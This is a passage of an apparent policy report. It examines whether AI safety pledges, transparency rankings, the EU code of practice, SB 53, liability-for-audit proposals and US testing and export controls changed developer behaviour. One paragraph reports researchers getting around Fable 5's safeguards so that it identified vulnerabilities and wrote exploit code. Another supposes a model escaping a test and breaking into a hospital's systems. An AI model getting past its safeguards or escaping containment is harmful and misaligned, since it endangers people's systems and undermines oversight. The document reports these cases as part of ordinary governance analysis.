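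Several newspapers and newsletters reported that the companies had signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions "participants" from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies, but does not say that any company signed. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) likewise describes guidelines "developed with" the companies. The difference matters for holding a company to the text, because an executive who attended a meeting has not necessarily committed their employer to anything.

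Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten headings, including "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". Wang and colleagues struggled to decide whether a company had protected children. They would find it harder to decide whether it had treated prudence as common sense, because the phrase specifies no action that a company could fail to take.

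Ditchley says it did not set out to prescribe a regulatory system and hopes the principles will help people ask the right questions when AI creates new dilemmas. Stuart Russell, one of the AI Safety Index's reviewers, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies cannot go on as if they alone decide what happens.

According to Thesis9, each heading comes with practical implications, some of which are firmer. One is that anyone facing a very serious AI-assisted decision in health, education, security or justice should be able to appeal to a human being. A journalist could test that by asking a hospital or court that uses one of these companies' models how a patient or defendant would appeal. The hospital or court, not the developer, would usually have to provide that person, and no hospitals or courts were among the companies at the palace.

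## How can one tell whether a ranking or a pledge changed anything?

A pledge can change nothing even if every large developer signs it. To find out whether it had an effect, an evaluator has to answer five questions that are easy to confuse.

| Question | Evidence needed | State of the evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Lists of the companies invited and the companies that joined | Mostly known |
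| How exact is the duty? | The wording | Known, and the wording is often loose |
| Did companies keep it? | Published documents, or access to the company | Partly known, mainly from documents |
| Would they have acted differently without it? | The same companies before and after, plus similar companies outside the scheme | Some good evidence on disclosure, little on safety |
| Did harm fall? | Records of harm, with a comparison group | Not known |

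Proof that companies kept a pledge does not show that the pledge changed what they did. Sixteen companies signed the 2023 White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues found public proof for about half of what they had promised. But a company that was already attacking its own models to find flaws in June 2023 got the same credit as one that started because of the pledge, even though only the second company's work is additional.

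Nobody can measure whether a ranking or pledge has reduced harm from AI catastrophes, because there have been none to count. Even where records of harm exist, an apparent benefit can disappear when researchers make a better comparison, as happened with Los Angeles restaurant hygiene grades.

### Three rounds of the same ranking

The best evidence on whether a ranking causes changes that would not have happened anyway comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which ranks developers by how much they disclose. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published it three times since October 2023. In the first paper, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), they said they wanted to encourage developers to disclose more, as well as to track how much they disclosed.

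The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the first two editions, 32 covered what goes into a model, such as training data, labor and computing power. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 35 covered its distribution and use. Many have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as the one on what the developer pays the workers who prepare its data.

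| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Mean score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest and lowest | 54 and 12 | 85 and 33 | 95 and 14 |

The means suggest that developers opened up and then closed again, but both changes are partly due to how the researchers did the scoring.

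### What companies released when someone asked

For the 2024 edition, the researchers stopped searching the web for information and asked 19 companies to report on each indicator, and 14 did. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that these companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, published its first model card for the model under review. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, and reported the resulting carbon emissions.

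The release of 233 previously unpublished pieces of information by 14 companies is the best direct evidence that a ranking has changed what AI developers do. The researchers asked specific questions, and the companies published answers within months. Some companies might have been about to release a few of these facts anyway, but that is unlikely to explain so many disclosures.

Without the new information, the 2024 average would have been about 44, so the scoring process accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise. The other seven points could reflect greater openness since 2023, a different mix of companies, or facts the researchers had missed in their first search. The last explanation is plausible because in 2025 the researchers ran an AI agent alongside their own search for six companies, and it found relevant information they had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per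 company.

The effect was also very uneven. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, while OpenAI gained one, for clarifying what had happened to a tool for detecting AI-written text. Companies disclosed the most new information about data labor, largely because several explained that they had not used any outside data workers. That information is useful, but providing it did not require those companies to change their practices.

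It is less clear that a low score has a lasting effect. In 2024, the eight companies that the researchers had also scored in 2023 beat the six newcomers by only one point. If public embarrassment had made companies more open, the gap should have been wider. But the newcomers could read the 2023 questions and prepare, which may have narrowed the gap.

An earlier test of face recognition found a larger difference. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii in a study of errors on darker-skinned women. A year later, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' systems and added systems from Amazon and Kairos. The three companies had considerably narrowed the gaps in accuracy between demographic groups, while Amazon's and Kairos's gaps were about as large as the others' had been a year before. This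 study has the great advantage of measuring the products' performance rather than the companies' descriptions of them. But the first study had not covered Amazon or Kairos, so their systems may also have improved that year, from a worse starting point.

### How much of the 2025 fall was real?

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, list six companies whose scores fell after 2024. Their average change is

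(−2 − 5 − 6 − 29 − 37 − 14) / 6 = −15.5

This is close to the 17-point fall in the overall mean, but it doesn't confirm a general retreat, because the list includes only companies whose scores fell. Three other companies also appeared in both editions, and two of them rose sharply.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2024 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
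| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |

(In one passage Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the figures in the table fit the published average.)

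The nine companies scored in both years fell by an average of 6.1 points. The rest of the fall in the overall mean comes from changes in which companies took part. Five companies that averaged about 63 in 2024 were missing in 2025, which lowered the mean by 2.6 points. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 and lowered it by another 8.5.

The 6.1-point fall also partly reflects a change in who wrote the reports, rather than in how open the companies were. The researchers had to compile the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had both written their own the year before. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average score fell by only 1.9 points, although five of the seven scored lower.

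The questions also changed. In 2024 a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained into the model, so a company that published the same documents in both years could lose the point. Other changes made points easier to earn. A company now needs to name only its five largest sources of data of each kind, and it can get credit for saying that its cloud provider holds the energy figures. The stricter questions probably outweigh the easier ones, but nobody knows by how much, because companies did not have to answer 55 of the 2025 questions in 2024. For the same reason, nobody can convert −6.1 or −15.5 into an amount of lost transparency.

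Some of the retreat was real, because companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025 neither company disclosed this about its new model. Meta reported how many chips it had used to train Llama 2, but only the type of chip and the total hours for Llama 4. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports when researchers contacted them also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

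The ranking did not prevent Meta and OpenAI from disclosing less, but they might have disclosed even less without it. A rise or fall in scores is therefore weak evidence of whether a ranking worked.

### Selection: who signs and who answers

Companies that join a voluntary scheme usually differ from those that stay out, and an evaluator can easily mistake this difference for an effect of the scheme. In the 2025 Transparency Index, companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored 11.2 points higher than those that had not. But the code came out midway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues believe that it had not yet influenced how much companies disclosed. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped write the code, so the researchers had no obvious reason to play down its effect. If they are right, the gap came from differences between the companies rather than from the code.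 Removing IBM alone shrinks the gap to about 4 points.

Wang and colleagues scored the signatories of the White House commitments only once, so we also can't tell from their results how much the companies changed after signing. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. If the two groups would have scored 60 and 36 in June 2023, before anyone signed, the 24-point gap would be older than the pledge, and each group would have gained 9 points afterward. If both groups had started at 40, the early signatories would have gained 29 points and the later ones only 5.

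With little effort, an evaluator could use archived web pages to score the same companies as of June 2023. This would show how much each company changed, but not whether the pledge was the cause. To test that, the evaluator would also need to score developers that never signed, such as Mistral. If they improved just as much, the pledge probably made little difference.

Wan and colleagues checked whether writing a report raised a company's score in their own ranking. Companies that wrote their own 2025 reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Writing a report may raise a company's score because the company can include facts that outsiders could never find, or open companies may be more willing to write one. To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public,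 such as its terms of use or its model weights. Writing a report should not affect these indicators, yet the companies that had written one scored 4.6 out of 6, compared with 3.5 for the others, so part of the overall gap exists because these companies were already more open. But they led by only about 30 percent on these indicators, while their overall scores were about twice as high, which suggests that writing the reports also brought out new information.

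### Scoring to the test

A company that knows a ranking's questions can improve its answers without changing much else. Bommasani and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2024, 12 of the 14 companies described their models' risks, but only five satisfied the indicator on testing for unintended harm, such as bias, and only four satisfied the indicator on testing for deliberate misuse. Describing a risk and testing for it earn one point each, so a company that wants a better score will start with the description.

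A company's score also partly reflects how much staff time it can spare. In 2025 the researchers sent each company a draft of its scores and invited corrections, after which the average score rose by 9.7 points and AI21 Labs' score rose by 19. IBM, which had the highest score ever, formatted almost all its answers like the examples the researchers had supplied. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy. Putting in this extra work isn't cheating, since the researchers want to persuade companies to disclose more.

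Each company that reports also chooses, in consultation with the researchers, which of its models they will score, so it could pick the one it finds easiest to be open about. IBM's was a small model that it says cost about $10 million to build. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. A high score is therefore easier to get for a company with fewer secrets to protect.

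Some disclosures are useful even if a company made them only to raise its score. Wang and colleagues found nothing public on the security of model weights from 11 of the 16 White House signatories. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index had described how they guard against theft, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. The two groups of companies overlap only partly. A description does not prove that the protections work, but outside experts can examine it for weaknesses.

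### Do the rankings agree?

If several independent rankings put the same company first, its position is less likely to depend on one set of questions. Four developers appear in all of the main rankings. Brackets show each developer's place among the four.

| Ranking | What it scores | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, October 2023 | Disclosure | 36 (4) | 48 (2) | 40 (3) | 54 (1) |
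| Review of 42 British practices, 2023 | Published policies | 82% (1) | 74% (3) | 75% (2) | 48% (4) |
| Transparency Index, May 2024 | Disclosure | 51 (2) | 49 (3) | 47 (4) | 60 (1) |
| White House commitments, end of 2024 | Public proof of promises | 80% (2) | 83% (1) | 77% (3) | 67% (4) |
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | Disclosure | 46 (1) | 35 (3) | 41 (2) | 31 (4) |
| SaferAI, framework scores | Safety frameworks | 34% (1) | 33% (2) | 20% (4) | 21% (3) |
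| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Policies, conduct and test results | 2.66 (1) | 2.28 (2) | 2.01 (3) | 1.32 (4) |

Anthropic comes first in four of the seven rows, and Meta comes last in four. But in October 2023 the Transparency Index ranked Meta first and Anthropic last, while the reviewers of the British practices ranked Anthropic first and Meta last. The Transparency Index gave Meta credit for Llama 2, which anyone could download and which came with a detailed technical report. The British reviewers marked Meta down for its weak protection of model weights. Both judgments were reasonable, because a model is easier to study once its weights are published, but the weights can no longer be protected.

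Meta's later fall in the Transparency Index has more to do with Meta's own disclosure than with the index's questions, since Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. The order of OpenAI and Google is less settled. OpenAI leads in five rows and Google in two, one of them by a single percentage point.

The rankings disagree even more about companies outside this group. IBM got 95 in the Transparency Index but only 53 percent for its White House commitments. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI's documentation about 80 percent, while it scored 14 in the Transparency Index. One reason is that a third of the Index's 2025 indicators concern data, computing power and other inputs. xAI earned at most 3 of those 34 points, and OpenAI and Anthropic did no better. Anthropic earned at least 43 of the other 66 points, or 65 percent, so its overall score of 46 mostly reflects secrecy about how it builds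 its models. That secrecy matters for copyright, but a reader concerned about biological weapons could reasonably ignore most of it.

These disagreements make it harder to detect a ranking's effect. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions of the Transparency Index, Anthropic gained only 10 points but rose from last to first of the four companies because OpenAI's and Meta's scores fell. Changes in particular practices are therefore a better measure of a company's progress than its rank.

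### Tracing a ranking's influence through interviews

A company's staff may be able to explain why it changed a policy, which scores cannot show. Lauren Kogen, a media researcher at Temple University, evaluated Ranking Digital Rights, a program that ranks internet and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression. She read the program's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Bommasani and colleagues report that she found the ranking had "clear influence".

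Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements* (Kogen, 2022) describes how campaigners used the ranking. Journalists often see campaigners as biased, so figures from a credible ranking made the campaigners' complaints easier to believe. The figures also gave news outlets evidence of misconduct that would have been expensive to uncover themselves. Because the ranking covered so many practices, groups with different causes, such as children's rights and democracy, could each find something relevant.

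But many of the groups, which were often small and overworked, did not know how to use the tens of thousands of data points in each edition. Kogen's academic article on the same evaluation, *From Statistics to Stories* (2024), therefore concludes that such rankings can help social movements "under certain circumstances". Her work is better evidence of how a ranking can have influence than of how much it has.

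Interviews are still more informative than a comparison of scores. In an article for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, the ranking's own team called its impact "clear" because 17 companies had improved between 2017 and 2018. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and companies were rewriting their privacy policies to comply with it, so some of those improvements might have happened without any ranking. An interviewer can at least ask whether the ranking or the regulation prompted a particular change.

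Interviews have their own biases. Ranking Digital Rights hired Kogen to do the evaluation, and people who agree to discuss a ranking may think better of it than those who refuse. A company may also credit a ranking for a change rather than admit that it feared a lawsuit. An interviewer studying AI developers could reduce these problems by talking to former employees and asking for dated evidence, such as drafts of a safety framework from before and after a bad grade. Some developers have already given Bommasani and colleagues an alternative explanation, saying that they took part because customers had asked about transparency.

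### A test that could work

A ranker could make a fairer comparison by introducing ratings in stages. It would score 30 developers privately on fixed questions, immediately publish the results for 15 chosen by lot, and hold back the other 15 for a year. Suppose both groups average 40 at the start, and a year later the published group averages 52 and the waiting group 47. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the ranking with 12 points, but comparing the two groups would credit it with only 5. Because the ranker chose the groups by lot, the way developers were divided could not explain that 5-point difference, except by chance.

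With so few companies, chance differences between the ranked group and the waiting group are a serious problem. Scores in the 2024 Transparency Index had a standard deviation of 14 points. With 15 companies in each group, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 10 points, so the ranker could not distinguish a real effect of 5 points from chance. Adjusting for each company's starting score might help, but there are fewer than 30 frontier developers to test. Companies in the waiting group might also improve early because they knew their turn was coming, which would hide part of the effect.

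Randomly selecting which indicators to publish for each company would make up for the small number of companies. The ranker would write 100 new indicators, choose 50 at random for each company, and publish its scores on those. It would keep the other 50 secret for a year and score both halves from public documents. With 14 companies, that gives 1,400 company-indicator pairs. The pairs are not fully independent, but a new law or a change of chief executive should affect both halves of a company's list about equally.

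Suppose a ranker publishes half of its indicators and keeps the other half secret. A company satisfies 20 in each half at first, and a year later satisfies 30 of the published ones and 24 of the secret ones. About 6 of the 10 new points in the published half can be attributed to the ranking. The other 4 probably would have come anyway, or were a side effect of, say, writing a fuller model card. If companies improved only on the published indicators, the ranker would also know that they were tailoring their work to the test. Companies would no doubt object to secret indicators, but the ranker could publish them at the end of the year and write new ones.

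Governments can randomly vary what happens after companies sign a pledge, even though they cannot randomly assign which companies sign. The White House could have asked eight of its 16 signatories, chosen at random, for a progress report after six months, and then checked whether those eight had done more than the others. The experiment would have cost almost nothing, although with only 16 companies it could have detected only a large effect.

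Any of these tests would be more convincing if the ranker also measured something that companies cannot improve just by writing better documents, such as how often a model helps with dangerous requests from a private test set. Counting real incidents would be even better in principle, but rankings and laws both encourage companies to report incidents, so a scheme that worked well might at first raise the number recorded.

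## What lies between a voluntary scheme and a mandate?

Several of the promises an evaluator might want to test are only partly voluntary. A company may be free to decide whether to sign a code, but once it signs, a regulator may check whether it complies. In other cases, a company writes its own safety framework and can be fined for ignoring it. Of the four arrangements in the table, three are in use and opt-in certification is only a proposal.

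| | What the company chooses | What binds it afterward | Who enforces it | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Whether to sign | The AI Act in any case, with the code as the yardstick | European Commission | Proving compliance some other way |
| SB 53's rule on frameworks | How strict its framework is | The framework as published | California's attorney general | Publishing a new version, with reasons, within 30 days |
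| Opt-in certification | Whether to join, and which certifier to use | The certifier's standards and a yearly audit | The certifier, under a government commission | Losing protection from some lawsuits |
| Federal testing before release | Officially, whether to take part | The testing agreement | Officially nobody, but the Commerce Department has used export controls | Unclear |

### Signing the EU's code

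The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to give companies a ready-made way to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, is for providers of the most advanced models.

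Under the transparency chapter, a company fills in a Model Documentation Form for each model. The form covers the model's design, training process, data, computing power and energy use, and marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national regulators or companies that build on the model. The company has to keep old versions for ten years. A regulator could use the form to investigate an accident, but the company doesn't have to publish it, so it won't help a journalist compare two models.

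Under the safety chapter, the company writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. This is closer to a safety case than anything in the American state laws. A developer with the biology results from the first section's hypothetical case would presumably have to give the AI Office the 40 and 15 percent figures and defend releasing the model anyway.

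Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and xAI (MLex, 2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must meet the transparency and copyright duties in its own way. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*).

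Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI get simpler compliance and more predictable enforcement, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), because officials will focus on whether they follow the code. Signatories can still be fined, but the Commission must take their commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine.

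A company that never signs the code, or signs and later withdraws, must still meet all its obligations under the Act. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. Meta may therefore have to explain why it left out some measures in the code it refused to sign. It can also expect more requests for information, since officials will initially know less about its methods. Meta evidently thought in 2025 that it could handle this burden, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone at that time.

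Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, but for models already on the market when the duties began, the European Commission cannot enforce the duties until 2027. By the time enforcement began, EU lawmakers had postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The only known enforcement so far has been requests for information, including the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies had signed the code, so signing does not exempt a company from scrutiny. It will be easier to judge whether the Commission treats signatories more leniently once it has investigated a similar problem at a company that did not sign.

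### Fines for breaking your own framework

SB 53 lets developers decide how strict their safety frameworks are, then requires them to follow what they wrote. If a large developer writes that outside experts "will" test every frontier model before release and then skips a test, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the violation. If the developer had written "may", skipping the test would not be a violation. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and the office must first learn that the test was skipped. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and they are probably the most likely source of that information.

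The obvious worry is that companies will promise less. The fine alone gives them little reason to. If a developer sees a 20 percent chance each year of wanting to skip the test, and thinks the attorney general would catch and prove half of such breaches, its expected fine is

0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $100,000 a year.

Few companies with more than $500 million in revenue would rewrite a safety policy to save that much. But a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and let the state's lawyers read internal emails. A company's own lawyers may insist on vague wording for those reasons, especially since the only drawback might be losing some points in a ranking.

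A developer can also withdraw a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons. SB 53 is therefore good for catching developers that quietly ignore their policies, but much weaker against those that openly change them.

The timing of earlier changes to companies' promises suggests that they did not need SB 53 as a reason to loosen them. OpenAI and xAI had loosened theirs by August 2025, before Governor Newsom signed the bill at the end of September. The bill was before the legislature for much of that year, so xAI could have been preparing for it, but OpenAI cited competitors as the reason for its change. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, and also cited competition. The companies may still have had legal motives, which they would be unlikely to disclose.

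A better test would compare the same passages in frameworks from before and after the law, including those of developers too small for SB 53's heavier duties. If only large developers had changed "will" to "may", the law would be the likely cause.

### Laws against deception

Laws against deception are much older and cover companies that SB 53 does not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For a first offense it usually obtains an order, and it can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 the FTC fined the company $5 billion for violating that order.

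A false sentence in a model card could fall under the same rule. In the hypothetical biology case, a developer that wrote "our tests found no benefit to novices" would be lying about its own results. It would still have a defense. A false statement is hard to punish as consumer deception if it wouldn't affect any customer's decision, and a business might buy a help-desk chatbot regardless of the biology results.

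Investors can more plausibly claim to care about safety, since a disaster could ruin the company. Securities law forbids statements to people buying or selling a company's shares that misstate important facts or mislead by leaving something out. An investor who sues for fraud must normally show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused a loss. American courts tend to dismiss claims based on general phrases such as "committed to safety", because no sensible investor relies on them.

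Both bodies of law are therefore better at punishing false statements of fact than weak promises. They can also encourage companies to withhold safety results, because a company that publishes none can't be caught misreporting them. SB 53 removes that option for large frontier developers, which must publish something on each required topic, however vague.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for an audit

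Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes offering developers legal protection if they accept oversight. A legislature would set up a commission to license several private certifiers. A developer could choose one, meet its published standards for safety and security, and be audited every year. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's model could no longer sue the developer for damages.

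Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to empty a pensioner's bank account. Today the pensioner could sue the developer and argue that it was careless about safeguards. If the developer were certified, the pensioner could sue only the fraudster. This protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so a hospital could still sue if a model escaped from a test and broke into its systems. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would apply as before.

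Ball's case rests partly on how American law treats other basic technologies. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company for carrying the call, and nobody sues an electricity company because a criminal used a computer. He also doubts that courts would set sensible standards. Judges and juries with no expertise would write the first rules for AI in whatever order the cases arrived, and plaintiffs would sue the richest defendant rather than the one most at fault. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a company using Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame.

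The comparison with phone companies is questionable because AI developers can do more to prevent misuse. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run filters to catch the rest, whereas phone companies don't listen to each call and cut off the suspicious ones. That gives more reason to hold developers responsible when they do this work badly.

Victims would also lose out. Ball notes that only about half of the money from injury lawsuits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal vaccine injury program. That is a reasonable criticism of lawsuits, but the vaccine program pays victims from a fund, and Ball's outline doesn't include one. The fraudster who cheated the pensioner may be penniless or impossible to find.

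Whether developers would join depends on how much they fear being sued. If certification costs a developer $15 million a year and it expects to lose $40 million a year in lawsuits over misuse, joining saves it $25 million. If judges dismiss most of these cases and it expects to lose only $5 million, joining costs it $10 million more than staying out. Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse, yet his scheme relies on developers fearing them. He also expects a certificate to have commercial value, particularly for selling to heavily regulated industries.

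Certifiers would compete for the business of the developers they police, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Ball proposes collective punishment to counter this. If a lax certifier let one developer cause a major harm, the commission could revoke the certifier's license, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. That gives careful developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But if four of the five largest developers used the same certifier, the commission might hesitate to expose all four to lawsuits for the fault of one. Ball accepts that the penalty is blunt and wants it only for serious misconduct.

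He also concedes that certifiers would need staff from the AI industry, some of whom would have a financial stake in the companies they audit. His suggested remedies include making staff sell their holdings, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and capping their share of the staff.

A legislature could offer less protection. One variant would fully protect a developer from liability only for incidents below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but victims could try to prove otherwise. Victims of a catastrophe could still sue, although the damages might exceed everything the company owned.

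### From testing agreements to an executive order

CAISI's testing agreements began as purely voluntary. Its predecessor announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, after CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

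The new agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model would do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for making the results public.

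Trump added a more formal process on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide which models are good enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

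The order is about hacking, so it might not cover a model that was ordinary at hacking but dangerous in biology. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the administration designed a workable system and should have made it mandatory. But a commentary in Just Security argues that Trump would have needed a new or existing act of Congress to do so lawfully, and his order cites none.

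### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a different law to restrict two models that Anthropic had just released.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a license for foreigners to use either model; Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
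| June 26 | The department exempts some trusted partners for Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls |
| July 8 | The government reportedly clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls in an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export license for a particular product. The letter covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so Americans lost access too.

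Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why lawyers were surprised. Earlier rules had covered a model's weights, but Lutnick appeared to be controlling the model itself. For years the department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have it. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the controls to the whole world.

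The danger the models posed is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that withdrawing models over such a narrow flaw in their safeguards would halt almost all new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it says that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the government's concern, so it is hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

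Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, and computing power for their research. According to DW, Lutnick wrote to the company that he had lifted the restrictions after it agreed to a list of conditions. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway. But it is hard to call a company's promises voluntary when it makes them while the government is keeping the company's best products off the market.

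### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The administration sets the standard a model has to meet, decides who gets it early and influences when the public can have it. OpenAI complied with a mere request two weeks after watching what happened to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", and the company did not want such a process to "become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

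Critics on the right have made the same argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the testing program a de facto involuntary approval system. In July, officials also began deciding which companies got early access to the most advanced models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

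A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the June letter before a House committee. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. He testified that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that such letters did not require review by other agencies. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited the bureau's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. On this account, the government restricted foreign access to two products because of a specific danger and lifted the restrictions when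 the danger had eased.

That description fits the Anthropic case in one respect, because a license is permission in advance and Anthropic released Fable 5 without needing any. Even Conner accepts that the government's action may have been legitimate. The GPT-5.6 case looks more like licensing, because OpenAI held back a broad launch until officials were satisfied.

Kessler himself gave the critics their best evidence when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. A developer can still legally decline to take part, but it has to consider how the bureau might respond.

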